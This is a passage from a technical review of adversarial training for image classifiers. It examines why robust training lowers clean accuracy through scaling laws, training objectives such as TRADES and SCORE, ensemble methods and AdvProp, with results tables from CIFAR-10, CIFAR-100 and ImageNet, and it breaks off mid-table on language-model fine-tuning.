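It may also apply when training stops early. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images tends to peak partway through adversarial training and then fall, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak avoids the fall, but the network may not yet have learned the rare examples. More data should help in either case, since a larger collection contains more rare examples, such as hairless cats.

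### Can a network be too small to be robust?

A simple classifier can be accurate without being robust even when a more complicated one could be both. Nakkiran gave examples of this in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (2019). More data would not remove a loss caused by using too simple a classifier.

In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, adding one simple step to a linear classifier can make it robust. Every pixel is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. With many pixels, a linear classifier can be very accurate. But each pixel adds so little to the score that a small perturbation budget is enough to change the classification, and no linear classifier is robust beyond that budget. If the classifier first rounds every pixel to +1 or −1, it removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one training example is then enough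 for both accuracy and robustness.

Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and with a similar thresholding step, networks needed fewer MNIST images to become robust. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy so little on MNIST.

A more general result comes from Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, who in 2021 related the smoothness of a network to its number of weights, or parameters. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisily labeled examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow, they proved that, roughly,

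$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters can be enough to fit the data, but the constant is then at least of order √d. The network needs about nd parameters to make the constant small. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) interprets results of this kind, together with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, to mean that robust training needs a lot of both data and parameters.

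For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-12 has 53 million parameters and a WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, so the networks in use fall on both sides of this figure. The figure is only a rough guide, because the bound leaves out constant factors and images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the requirement. A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't imply a loss of clean accuracy.

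The evidence that networks are too small for current training sets is weak. Prach and Lampert trained robust networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. One of their designs reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy, depending on the training loss. They conclude that capacity isn't what currently limits performance, though they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

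Hou and Liu's measurements allow a direct check on clean accuracy, because they trained a small and a large network in the same way. Going from standard training to a budget of 8/255 cost the following:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.0 points | 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.8 points | 18.1 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.9 points | 10.0 points |

The larger network was more accurate than the smaller one on all three datasets, with both standard and adversarial training. But adversarial training lowered its accuracy by nearly the same amount, slightly less on two datasets and slightly more on the third.

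### What the scaling laws predict

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the largest study of data and network size together. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from programs trained to imitate CIFAR-10. The images varied in quality, which the researchers measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID is lower when the synthetic images are statistically closer to real ones, and zero when the statistics match.

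They then fitted a formula for the loss L on attacked test images, given N parameters and D training images. Slightly rearranged, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\eta}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third depends only on image quality, so scaling can't remove it. With synthetic images from one of the better image generators (an FID of 1.76), the loss can't fall below about 0.56. With perfect images the minimum is 0.48, or 0.52 in a more complicated version of the formula. The simpler formula predicted the loss well on two sets of synthetic images left out of the fit, but it failed on the set with the worst quality.

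Bartoldson and colleagues converted these losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. They estimate that people also score about 90%. Matching that would take a network about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network, which has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, took a little over 10²¹, so the 10³⁰ figure extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion.

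The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and training data. When image quality is high, the two should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous leader on CIFAR-10, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, had a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about one point higher than the leader's, and a clean accuracy of 93.11%.

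None of this predicts how much clean accuracy is lost. The L in the formula is the TRADES loss, which is the ordinary loss on unaltered images plus five times a penalty for predictions that change when the image is perturbed. A lower L could come from better clean accuracy, more stable predictions or both. The plateau is a limit on robust accuracy. It implies only that clean accuracy would be at least 90%, which the best network already exceeds. The study also has no standard networks trained on the same synthetic images, so it can't show whether the gap in clean accuracy closes with scale.

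The clean accuracies the paper does report suggest slow progress. The best network's robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of the network with 79 million parameters, but its clean accuracy was only 0.6 points higher. Synthetic images don't seem to limit clean accuracy much. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 93.27%, although most of the others were also trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

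### Adversarial training on a billion images

Recent vision-language models are trained on much larger and more varied collections of images. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Many chat systems that accept images use CLIP or a similar model to process them.

A huge training set doesn't make a model like CLIP robust without adversarial training. In tests reported in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), the original CLIP had no robustness at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same design but different training data, and reports that adding data without controlling its quality helped little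 under attack.

Most robust versions of CLIP start from the finished model and add a short period of adversarial training on a smaller dataset. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* uses COCO, a relatively small set of captioned photographs, because of limited computing. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural variations in images, without computed attacks, and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases across classification, image segmentation and question answering. The original training on hundreds of millions of pictures evidently didn't prevent this. But the adversarial stage used far fewer pictures, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training with abundant data.

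*Double Visual Defense* (2025) comes closer to a real test. Its model, ΔCLIP, trains against attacks from the start on DataComp-1B, more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, training begins with 112 × 112 pixel images and two-step attacks, then moves to 224 × 224 with three steps and finally to 336 × 336 with four, which is still fewer than the ten steps usually used to train CIFAR-10 networks.

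Measuring how much accuracy ΔCLIP loses to adversarial training would require a standard model with the same design, trained on the same billion images in the same three stages but without the attacks. OpenAI's CLIP is not a suitable baseline because it learned from different images.

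## Does the training objective demand more than robustness requires?

Adversarial training may lower accuracy on ordinary images because its objective is stricter than robustness requires. If so, part of the drop in accuracy comes from the objective, and a better objective could remove that part without more data or a larger network.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes three definitions of robustness, which differ in strictness. A classifier can be required to give the correct answer for every image within the perturbation budget, to classify the original image correctly and keep that answer across the budget, or only to keep its answer, right or wrong. A classifier can meet the last definition without being accurate. For example, one that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer but is right on only one CIFAR-10 image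 in ten.

All three definitions concern only the network's answer. Training uses the network's probabilities instead, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers and so gives no gradient to follow. A requirement on probabilities can be stricter than one on answers.

### How TRADES splits robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which starts from a simple count. An image counts as a robust error if the network misclassifies it unaltered, or if the network classifies it correctly but some allowed perturbation changes the answer. No image can do both, so the two shares add up:

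$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the answer changes.

Suppose network A misclassifies 5 of 100 images, and an attacker can change the answer on 45 of the others. Network B misclassifies 13, and the attacker can change 35. A has a robust error of 50% and B has 48%, so minimizing robust error selects B, although B is 8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. If we multiply the boundary error (the 45% and 35% that the attacker can change) by a weight β, the totals are 5 + 45β and 13 + 35β, and B has the lower total only when β is above 0.8.

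The split doesn't prove that a tradeoff must exist, because both errors could be zero. To show that one can exist, Zhang and colleagues divided the numbers from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε and gave neighboring stripes opposite labels. The Bayes classifier makes no clean errors, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. However, pushing a point into the next stripe also changes its correct label. The example violates the margin condition of Suggala and colleagues, so it is a poor model of photographs whose classes are far apart.

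TRADES replaces both counts with smooth losses. Write f(x) for the network's class probabilities on an image x, and x′ for a perturbed copy:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\,\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's predictions on the unaltered and perturbed images, so the attack searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a sum of this kind limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error, and that no tighter limit holds for every distribution. They extended the method to more classes but did not prove a similar limit.

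The second term doesn't involve the label, so robust self-training can apply it to unlabeled images. But the term is stricter than the boundary error. It penalizes a network for changing its answer on an image it already gets wrong, where the change can't add a robust error, and for changing its probabilities even when the answer stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

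| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Raising the weight from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1 point. On MNIST, where the perturbation budget was 0.1, raising the weight over the same range lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

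With a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES at a weight of 1 had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Raising the weight to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.61% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.92%. A standard network of the same design reached 95.29% clean accuracy, so TRADES still lost 6.7 points at the lower weight.

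TRADES doesn't reliably outperform ordinary adversarial training. In Hou and Liu's experiments with a ResNet-18, it had lower clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (81.92% versus 84.07%) and lower robust accuracy (41.50% versus 43.10%). They also cite earlier work in which ordinary adversarial training achieved similar tradeoffs through changes to the training budget. The weight in TRADES seems mainly to select a point on an existing tradeoff.

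### One budget, wide margins and hard labels

Other researchers have looked for specific demands that training could drop, such as using the same perturbation budget for every image. An image that is hard to tell from another class may need a smaller budget than a clear one, especially if a perturbation of 8/255 would change what people see in it. In 2020, Gavin Ding and colleagues proposed max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which sets each image's budget by that image's distance from the decision boundary, so hard images get smaller perturbations.

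Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2022 that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the training images than necessary in some directions, into regions that should belong to other classes. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds helper images that are twice as far from the originals as the attacked images are. Each helper is labeled with the wrong class that a standard network assigns to the attacked image. This trains the network to place the boundary between the attacked image and its helper.

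A third fault is that adversarial training trains the network to classify an attacked cat as a cat with 100% probability, even if the perturbation has made the picture more ambiguous. If the network can't learn a general pattern that supports this certainty, it may memorize the image. Temporal ensembling (TE), which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues applied to this problem in 2022, also trains the network toward an average of its own earlier predictions. ADR, from 2024, replaces the fixed label with softer probabilities meant to reflect the effect of the attack.

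*Robust Alignment* collects published results for all four methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. The table sets them beside the paper's own run of ordinary adversarial training, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Method | What it changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | – | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| MMA | Budget for each image | 60.60% | 18.40% |
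| HAT | Width of the margin | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| TE | Certainty of the label | 56.45% | 26.30% |
| ADR | Certainty of the label | 56.54% | 26.42% |

MMA gained 4 points of clean accuracy but lost more than a quarter of the robust accuracy, partly because the test still attacks every image with the full 8/255. HAT has the best balance, gaining 2.6 points of clean accuracy and losing 1.3 points of robust accuracy. Contrary to what this explanation predicts, the softer labels raised robust accuracy and left clean accuracy unchanged. Certainty about attacked images may therefore reduce robustness, but there is no evidence in these figures that it lowers clean accuracy.

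These comparisons are rough because the results come from different papers with different training recipes. *Robust Alignment* even lists identical CIFAR-100 figures for MMA under two different network designs. Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 reached 75.42% on CIFAR-100, at least 14 points above every method in the table.

### When the label probabilities vary within the budget

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, found a fault in the definition of robust error itself. Let p(x) be the true label probabilities for an image and q(x) the network's. The usual error compares the network's output on the perturbed image with the true probabilities for the original. Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares both at the perturbed image:

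$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x),\, q(x')\big)\Big] \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} D\big(p(x'),\, q(x')\big)\Big]$$

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The usual definition requires the model's output to stay the same for every perturbation within the budget, even where the true label probabilities change, whereas SCORE requires the output to match those probabilities at each perturbed input.

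Imagine two equally common pictures that an attacker can turn into each other. The first is a cat with probability 90% and the second with probability 60%. Take D to be the difference in the probability of "cat", and compare a network that reports the true probabilities with one that says 75% for both:

| Network's output for the two pictures | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (the truth) | 0.30 | 0 |
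| 75% and 75% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

By the usual definition, the truth is less robust than a blurred version of it. This is also true under the KL divergence, the measure used in the original definition, which gives the truth an error of about 0.27 and the blurred version 0.06.

Nobody can train on SCORE directly, because nobody knows the true label probabilities of a perturbed photograph. But if D obeys the triangle inequality, Pang and colleagues showed that

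$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. In the example C is 0.30. Lowering the usual error at first forces SCORE down as well. Once the usual error falls below C, however, SCORE can no longer be zero, and any further reduction forces the network away from the truth. Pang and colleagues saw this in a one-dimensional simulation, where SCORE began to rise at about the point where the usual error reached C. They suggest that it helps explain robust overfitting.

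This is a real flaw in the objective, but it doesn't necessarily lower clean accuracy. Both networks in the example answer "cat" for both pictures, so they are equally accurate. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the perturbation budget, and they point out that the two definitions then agree if only the predicted label counts, not the confidence. The margin theorem of Suggala and colleagues gives the same result for the usual objective. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the blurring would make the network less confident but no less accurate. If it lowers accuracy in practice, the cause must be limited data or a network that isn't flexible enough.

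The remedy they tested replaces the KL divergence with the squared difference between the probabilities. Unsquared distances fit the theory better, but training with them worked poorly. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. The WideResNets were also trained on a million synthetic images.

| Dataset, network and method | Clean, usual loss | Clean, squared error | Robust, usual loss | Robust, squared error |
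|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary | 82.46% | 82.13% | 48.39% | 49.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% | 83.50% | 49.14% | 49.44% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.97% | 88.61% | 60.73% | 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | 86.94% | 89.01% | 63.58% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16, TRADES | 60.46% | 65.56% | 33.49% | 33.05% |

The change did not improve clean accuracy in ordinary adversarial training. With TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points at almost the same robustness, a better result than any method in the previous table achieved.

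Much of the gain for the large networks may come from lowering the TRADES weight rather than from squared error. The squared-error results for the WideResNets use a weight of 3. When Pang and colleagues trained the WideResNet-28-10 with squared error and a weight of 6, its clean accuracy was 86.64%, only 0.7 points higher than with the usual loss. Lowering the weight to 3 added another 2 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. So with a large network and extra images, a heavy penalty on changed predictions seems to lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness, which is the clearest evidence that the training objective can demand more than robustness requires.

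Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a tradeoff remains in practice. They attribute it to limited data, since their definition only guarantees that accuracy and robustness are compatible on the full distribution.

### Letting the output change with the perturbation

Two more recent methods also start from the idea that a network should be free to respond to a perturbation as long as its answer stays the same. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) measured how much an attack changes the outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The outputs changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. The opposite was true of a standard network under random noise. Wang and Liu concluded that adversarial training over-learns the hard images, making the network treat perturbations as noise when it could use them to place its decision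 boundary better.

That measurement can be explained more simply. An image close to the boundary needs only a small change in output to cross it, and an image that the network already misclassifies needs none. Both count as successful attacks here, so we would expect successful attacks to show smaller changes even if the network had not over-learned anything.

Their remedy, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), adds a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty applies when the network's output for the image halfway between the original and the attacked version differs from the average of its outputs for those two versions. This encourages the output to change evenly between them, but doesn't force it to change, since a constant output also meets the condition.

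*Robust Alignment* (April 2026) also varies the perturbation budget by image. It defines boundary images as those the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing or removing the training perturbations on these images barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This makes sense if training rarely makes boundary images robust, since a network that fails on an image at 0.8/255 is unlikely to learn to withstand 8/255.

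The resulting method, RAAT, uses small perturbations on boundary images and adds a consistency penalty. It alters each training image in two random ways, attacks both copies, and blends the attacked copies. The penalty applies when the model's prediction for this blend differs from the blend of its predictions for the two copies before the attack.

Both papers tested their methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at 8/255. MART, one of the baselines, is a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. Another baseline, Consistency-AT, trains the model to make similar predictions on two randomly altered copies of an image after both are attacked.

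| Baseline and addition | Clean before | Clean after | Robust before | Robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary + RPAT | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| TRADES + RPAT | 79.67% | 80.02% | 47.62% | 47.47% |
| MART + RPAT | 77.93% | 75.44% | 46.70% | 47.03% |
| Consistency-AT + RPAT | 83.42% | 84.12% | 47.72% | 48.98% |
| Ordinary + RAAT | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |

The gains in clean accuracy are all below one point, and with MART clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points. RPAT's gain of 0.28 points over ordinary adversarial training could be chance, because repeated runs of that baseline varied by about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains over ordinary adversarial training were larger. Clean accuracy rose from 56.56% to 58.22% with RPAT and to 58.53% with RAAT, while robustness stayed about the same.

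The smaller budgets may contribute little to RAAT's improvement. Consistency-AT, which also compares randomly altered versions of an image but keeps the full budget, has 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy, both within 0.3 points of RAAT's. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, RAAT's clean accuracy was 0.05 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 points lower on CIFAR-100.

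### Training across a range of budgets

Hou and Liu (September 2026) avoid training for a single budget in another way, by giving the network the budget as an input. They train it on perturbations of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255, drawing unaltered images more often than any other level. A small extra network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's features, so one set of weights can behave differently at each level.

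With the budget set to 0, the ResNet-18 version comes within 1.3 points of its standard counterpart's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is barely robust at that setting, with 11.68% accuracy against PGD at 8/255. Like networks that keep separate normalization for clean and perturbed images, it performs best only when someone specifies in advance which kind of image it will receive.

The fairer comparison fixes the setting at 8/255 for all images. The network then reaches 87.44% clean accuracy, 3.4 points more than ordinary adversarial training, and against PGD it is also 2 points more robust. Under AutoAttack the advantage in robustness disappears:

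| Network | Ordinary adversarial training, AutoAttack 8/255 | Budget as an input, AutoAttack 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.29% | 25.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37.51% | 24.47% |

In these figures from Hou and Liu's appendix, the gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of 6 to 13 points of robust accuracy. This contradicts their claim that their method matches or beats the best baseline under every attack. The baseline is also weak. Wang and Liu measured a higher robust accuracy, 46.74%, for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 under the same attack, perhaps because they kept the network from the point in training when it was most robust.

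Varying the perturbation budget during training, without giving it to the network as an input, has a similar effect. Hou and Liu trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on uniformly chosen budgets. Its clean accuracy was 87.59%, 3.5 points higher than that of a ResNet-18 trained only at 8/255, but its robust accuracy against PGD was lower, at 39.21% compared with 43.10%.

### Mixing a standard network with a robust one

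MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the two RobustBench entries that exceed 95% clean accuracy by combining a robust network with a standard one. It needs no further training of either network. It averages their probabilities, with weight α on the robust network:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)$$

This works because a robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS first transforms the robust network's outputs to widen that difference.

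Suppose α is 0.6 and the picture shows a cat. In the table, each entry is the probability of "cat", and the only alternative is "dog":

| Situation | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture, robust network unsure | 99% | 45% | 66.6% | Cat |
| Attacked picture, robust network confident | 1% | 90% | 54.4% | Cat |
| Attacked picture, robust network less confident | 1% | 70% | 42.4% | Dog |

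The standard network corrects the robust one's mistake on the unaltered picture. Under attack, the standard network is useless, and the mixture is right only if the robust network is confident enough to outweigh it. The attacker can't change the answer if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 67 percentage points when α = 0.6.

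A mixture is still a function from images to labels, so MixedNUTS shows that one function can have about 95% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy. But no training procedure produced that function. The robust network inside it has lost the usual amount of clean accuracy, and the standard network makes up for some of that loss on pictures where the robust network is unsure. So the mixture doesn't show that adversarial training can avoid the loss. The mixture also loses some robustness, because it misclassifies some attacked pictures that the robust network would have classified correctly, like the one in the last row.

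How the confidences are transformed matters. Hou and Liu built an ensemble from networks trained at different budgets, and it had 94.46% clean accuracy but only 20.13% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255.

### Does any method match a standard network?

None of these methods reaches the clean accuracy of a matched standard network without giving up robustness. The WideResNet-34-10 allows a fairly close comparison. Wang and Liu's best version combines RPAT with weight averaging and CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, and reaches 87.57% clean accuracy and 55.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues' standard version is 7.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. For the ResNet-18, RPAT's best clean accuracy is 84.12%, 11 points below Hou and Liu's standard network.

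*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, October 2026) still describes the tradeoff as persistent. Its method keeps the training objective but updates only about 5% of the weights, those with the largest gradients under attack. Although the network was a transformer, a newer type than the convolutional networks above, and had already been trained on ImageNet, its clean accuracy was only 85.04% after full adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

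Using squared error and a lower TRADES weight gave the largest accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 that left robustness intact, raising the WideResNet-28-10 from 85.97% to 88.61%. Hou and Liu's standard network of the same design, trained without synthetic images, reached 95.37%, so the gain closed a little over a quarter of the gap. Excessive demands in the objective may explain about that much of the loss, and perhaps more, since every remedy so far only approximates the objective its designers wanted.

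## When does adversarial training raise clean accuracy?

Many reported gains in clean accuracy, such as those of Redgrave and Czajka, are relative to ordinary adversarial training. An exception to the usual drop in accuracy has to beat standard training. Besides small gains on very small sets of handwritten digits, there are a few such cases, and they help test the explanations for the drop.

### Separate normalization for attacked images

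The best-known exception is AdvProp, a method that Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. It changes batch normalization, a step in most image networks that rescales the values x in each channel using their mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of images:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Training sets the scale γ and the shift β. Suppose a channel averages 1.0 on unaltered images and 1.4 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean μ is 1.2, which is wrong for both.

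AdvProp therefore gives the network two sets of normalization layers, a main set for unaltered images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. Both kinds of image share all the other weights. For each batch, AdvProp attacks the images through the auxiliary set, computes the loss on each kind of image through its own set, and updates the weights using the sum of the two losses. After training, it discards the auxiliary set.

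The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet. The last two columns both use unaltered and attacked images, with a training budget of 4/255.

| Network | Standard training | Mixed, shared normalization | Mixed, separate normalization (AdvProp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% |
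| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The ResNets lost accuracy when clean and adversarial images shared normalization, but gained accuracy when the two were normalized separately. The small EfficientNet also needed a weaker attack to improve, and it reached 77.6% with perturbations of 1/255. The large EfficientNet improved even with shared normalization, which fits the idea that small networks have trouble learning both kinds of image. But the ResNet-200, also a large network, lost 1.4 points with shared normalization, so Xie and colleagues suggest that the architecture matters too.

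The gains were larger on difficult pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%. However, AdvProp takes a lot of computing, and *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp's performance drops severely when training is shortened to reduce it.

### Two distributions or two tasks?

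The network that AdvProp keeps is probably not robust. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in a similar way, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and tested each set of normalization layers. In other runs, they separated only the statistics (μ and σ) or only the learned scale and shift (γ and β).

| What the network keeps separate | Layers used in the test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
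|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% |
| Everything | Main | 94.91% | 0.10% |
| Everything | Auxiliary | 82.77% | 46.19% |
| Scale and shift only | Main | 94.74% | 0.04% |
| Scale and shift only | Auxiliary | 81.86% | 44.63% |
| Statistics only | Main | 89.22% | 42.95% |
| Statistics only | Auxiliary | 85.49% | 42.96% |

Keeping everything separate in effect produces two networks that share most of their weights. One is accurate but fragile, and the other is robust but has lost the usual amount of clean accuracy. The same loss appears in AdvProp when we run unaltered images through the auxiliary layers. EfficientNet-B7 then scores 83.3%, 1.2 points below standard training, and B0 scores 73.7%, 3.6 points below.

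Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found the same division on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. Their ResNet-152 gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy through the main layers. Through the auxiliary layers, it withstood a 2,000-step attack on 38.3% of images, compared with 39.2% for a network trained only on attacked images and 20.9% for one with shared normalization. (The attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any mistake.)

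They proposed that this happens because unaltered and attacked images come from different distributions, which one set of statistics can't describe. As evidence, they showed that the two sets of layers record very different means and variances. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar difference between a standard network and an adversarially trained one, though two separately trained networks might differ anyway.

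Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in this evidence. The two sets of layers also have different scales and shifts, which change the values that reach later layers. When attacked and unaltered images pass through the same scales and shifts, their statistics are close, and no further apart than those of unaltered images and images with random noise of the same size. Normalizing each kind of image with the other's statistics also worked about as well as using its own.

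Their alternative is that the network's two tasks, accuracy and robustness, need different learned settings. The table supports this, because separating only the scale and shift has nearly the same effect as separating everything. It also fits the explanation based on fragile patterns. A scale near zero turns a channel off, so the auxiliary layers could suppress channels that carry fragile patterns while the main layers keep using them.

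The statistics also have some effect. With separate statistics but a shared scale and shift, the main layers reached 89.22% clean and 42.95% robust accuracy, a good balance for a ResNet-18. With the same arrangement at a budget of 16/255, however, the main layers had no robustness.

AdvProp is compatible with the view that robustness requires giving up useful patterns, since its accurate branch doesn't give them up. The accuracy gain looks like the benefit of data augmentation, which is consistent with explanations based on limited data. It fits less well with the idea that attacked images mainly teach wrong labels, because the accurate branch shares its filters with the branch trained on those images. But few perturbations of size 4/255 on ImageNet should change what people see, so AdvProp is a weak test of that idea.

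### Rotations and shifts

Rotating a photograph usually changes its pixels by far more than 8/255, yet training against rotations can raise clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 images that they rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of the image's size. Worst-of-10 training tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each image and uses the one with the highest loss. The attack in the last column searches a grid of rotations and shifts.

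| Training method | Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Random rotations and shifts | None | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | None | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Robust self-training, random | 500,000 | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Robust self-training, worst-of-10 | 500,000 | 95.8% | 75.1% |

Worst-of-10 training raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points, or about 40 test images. Random rotations raised it just as much, so choosing the worst one improved robustness but not clean accuracy. The further rise to 95.8% may come entirely from the unlabeled images, which the standard network again lacked.

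Worst-case training with fixed labels doesn't have to lower accuracy. The effect seems to depend on the kind of perturbation. Objects in new photographs appear at different angles and positions, so rotated copies of training images resemble images the network will later classify. A network can also keep using a faint texture after an image is rotated, so it doesn't have to give up fragile patterns. According to the theory of learning from limited data, consistent perturbations can help or hurt, but the theory gives no practical way to predict which ones will help a deep network.

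These networks are robust only to rotations and shifts. Their training doesn't penalize responses to small pixel changes, so there is no reason to expect robustness at 8/255.

### Perturbing word vectors

Adversarial training often improves accuracy in language tasks. A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs these embeddings during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a specific task. It averages the weight updates from every step of the attack instead of using only the last, so the model also learns from the weaker perturbations in earlier steps.

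The table shows test scores. BERT and RoBERTa are language models, GLUE is a set of nine language tasks, and ARC consists of school science questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard fine-tuning | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
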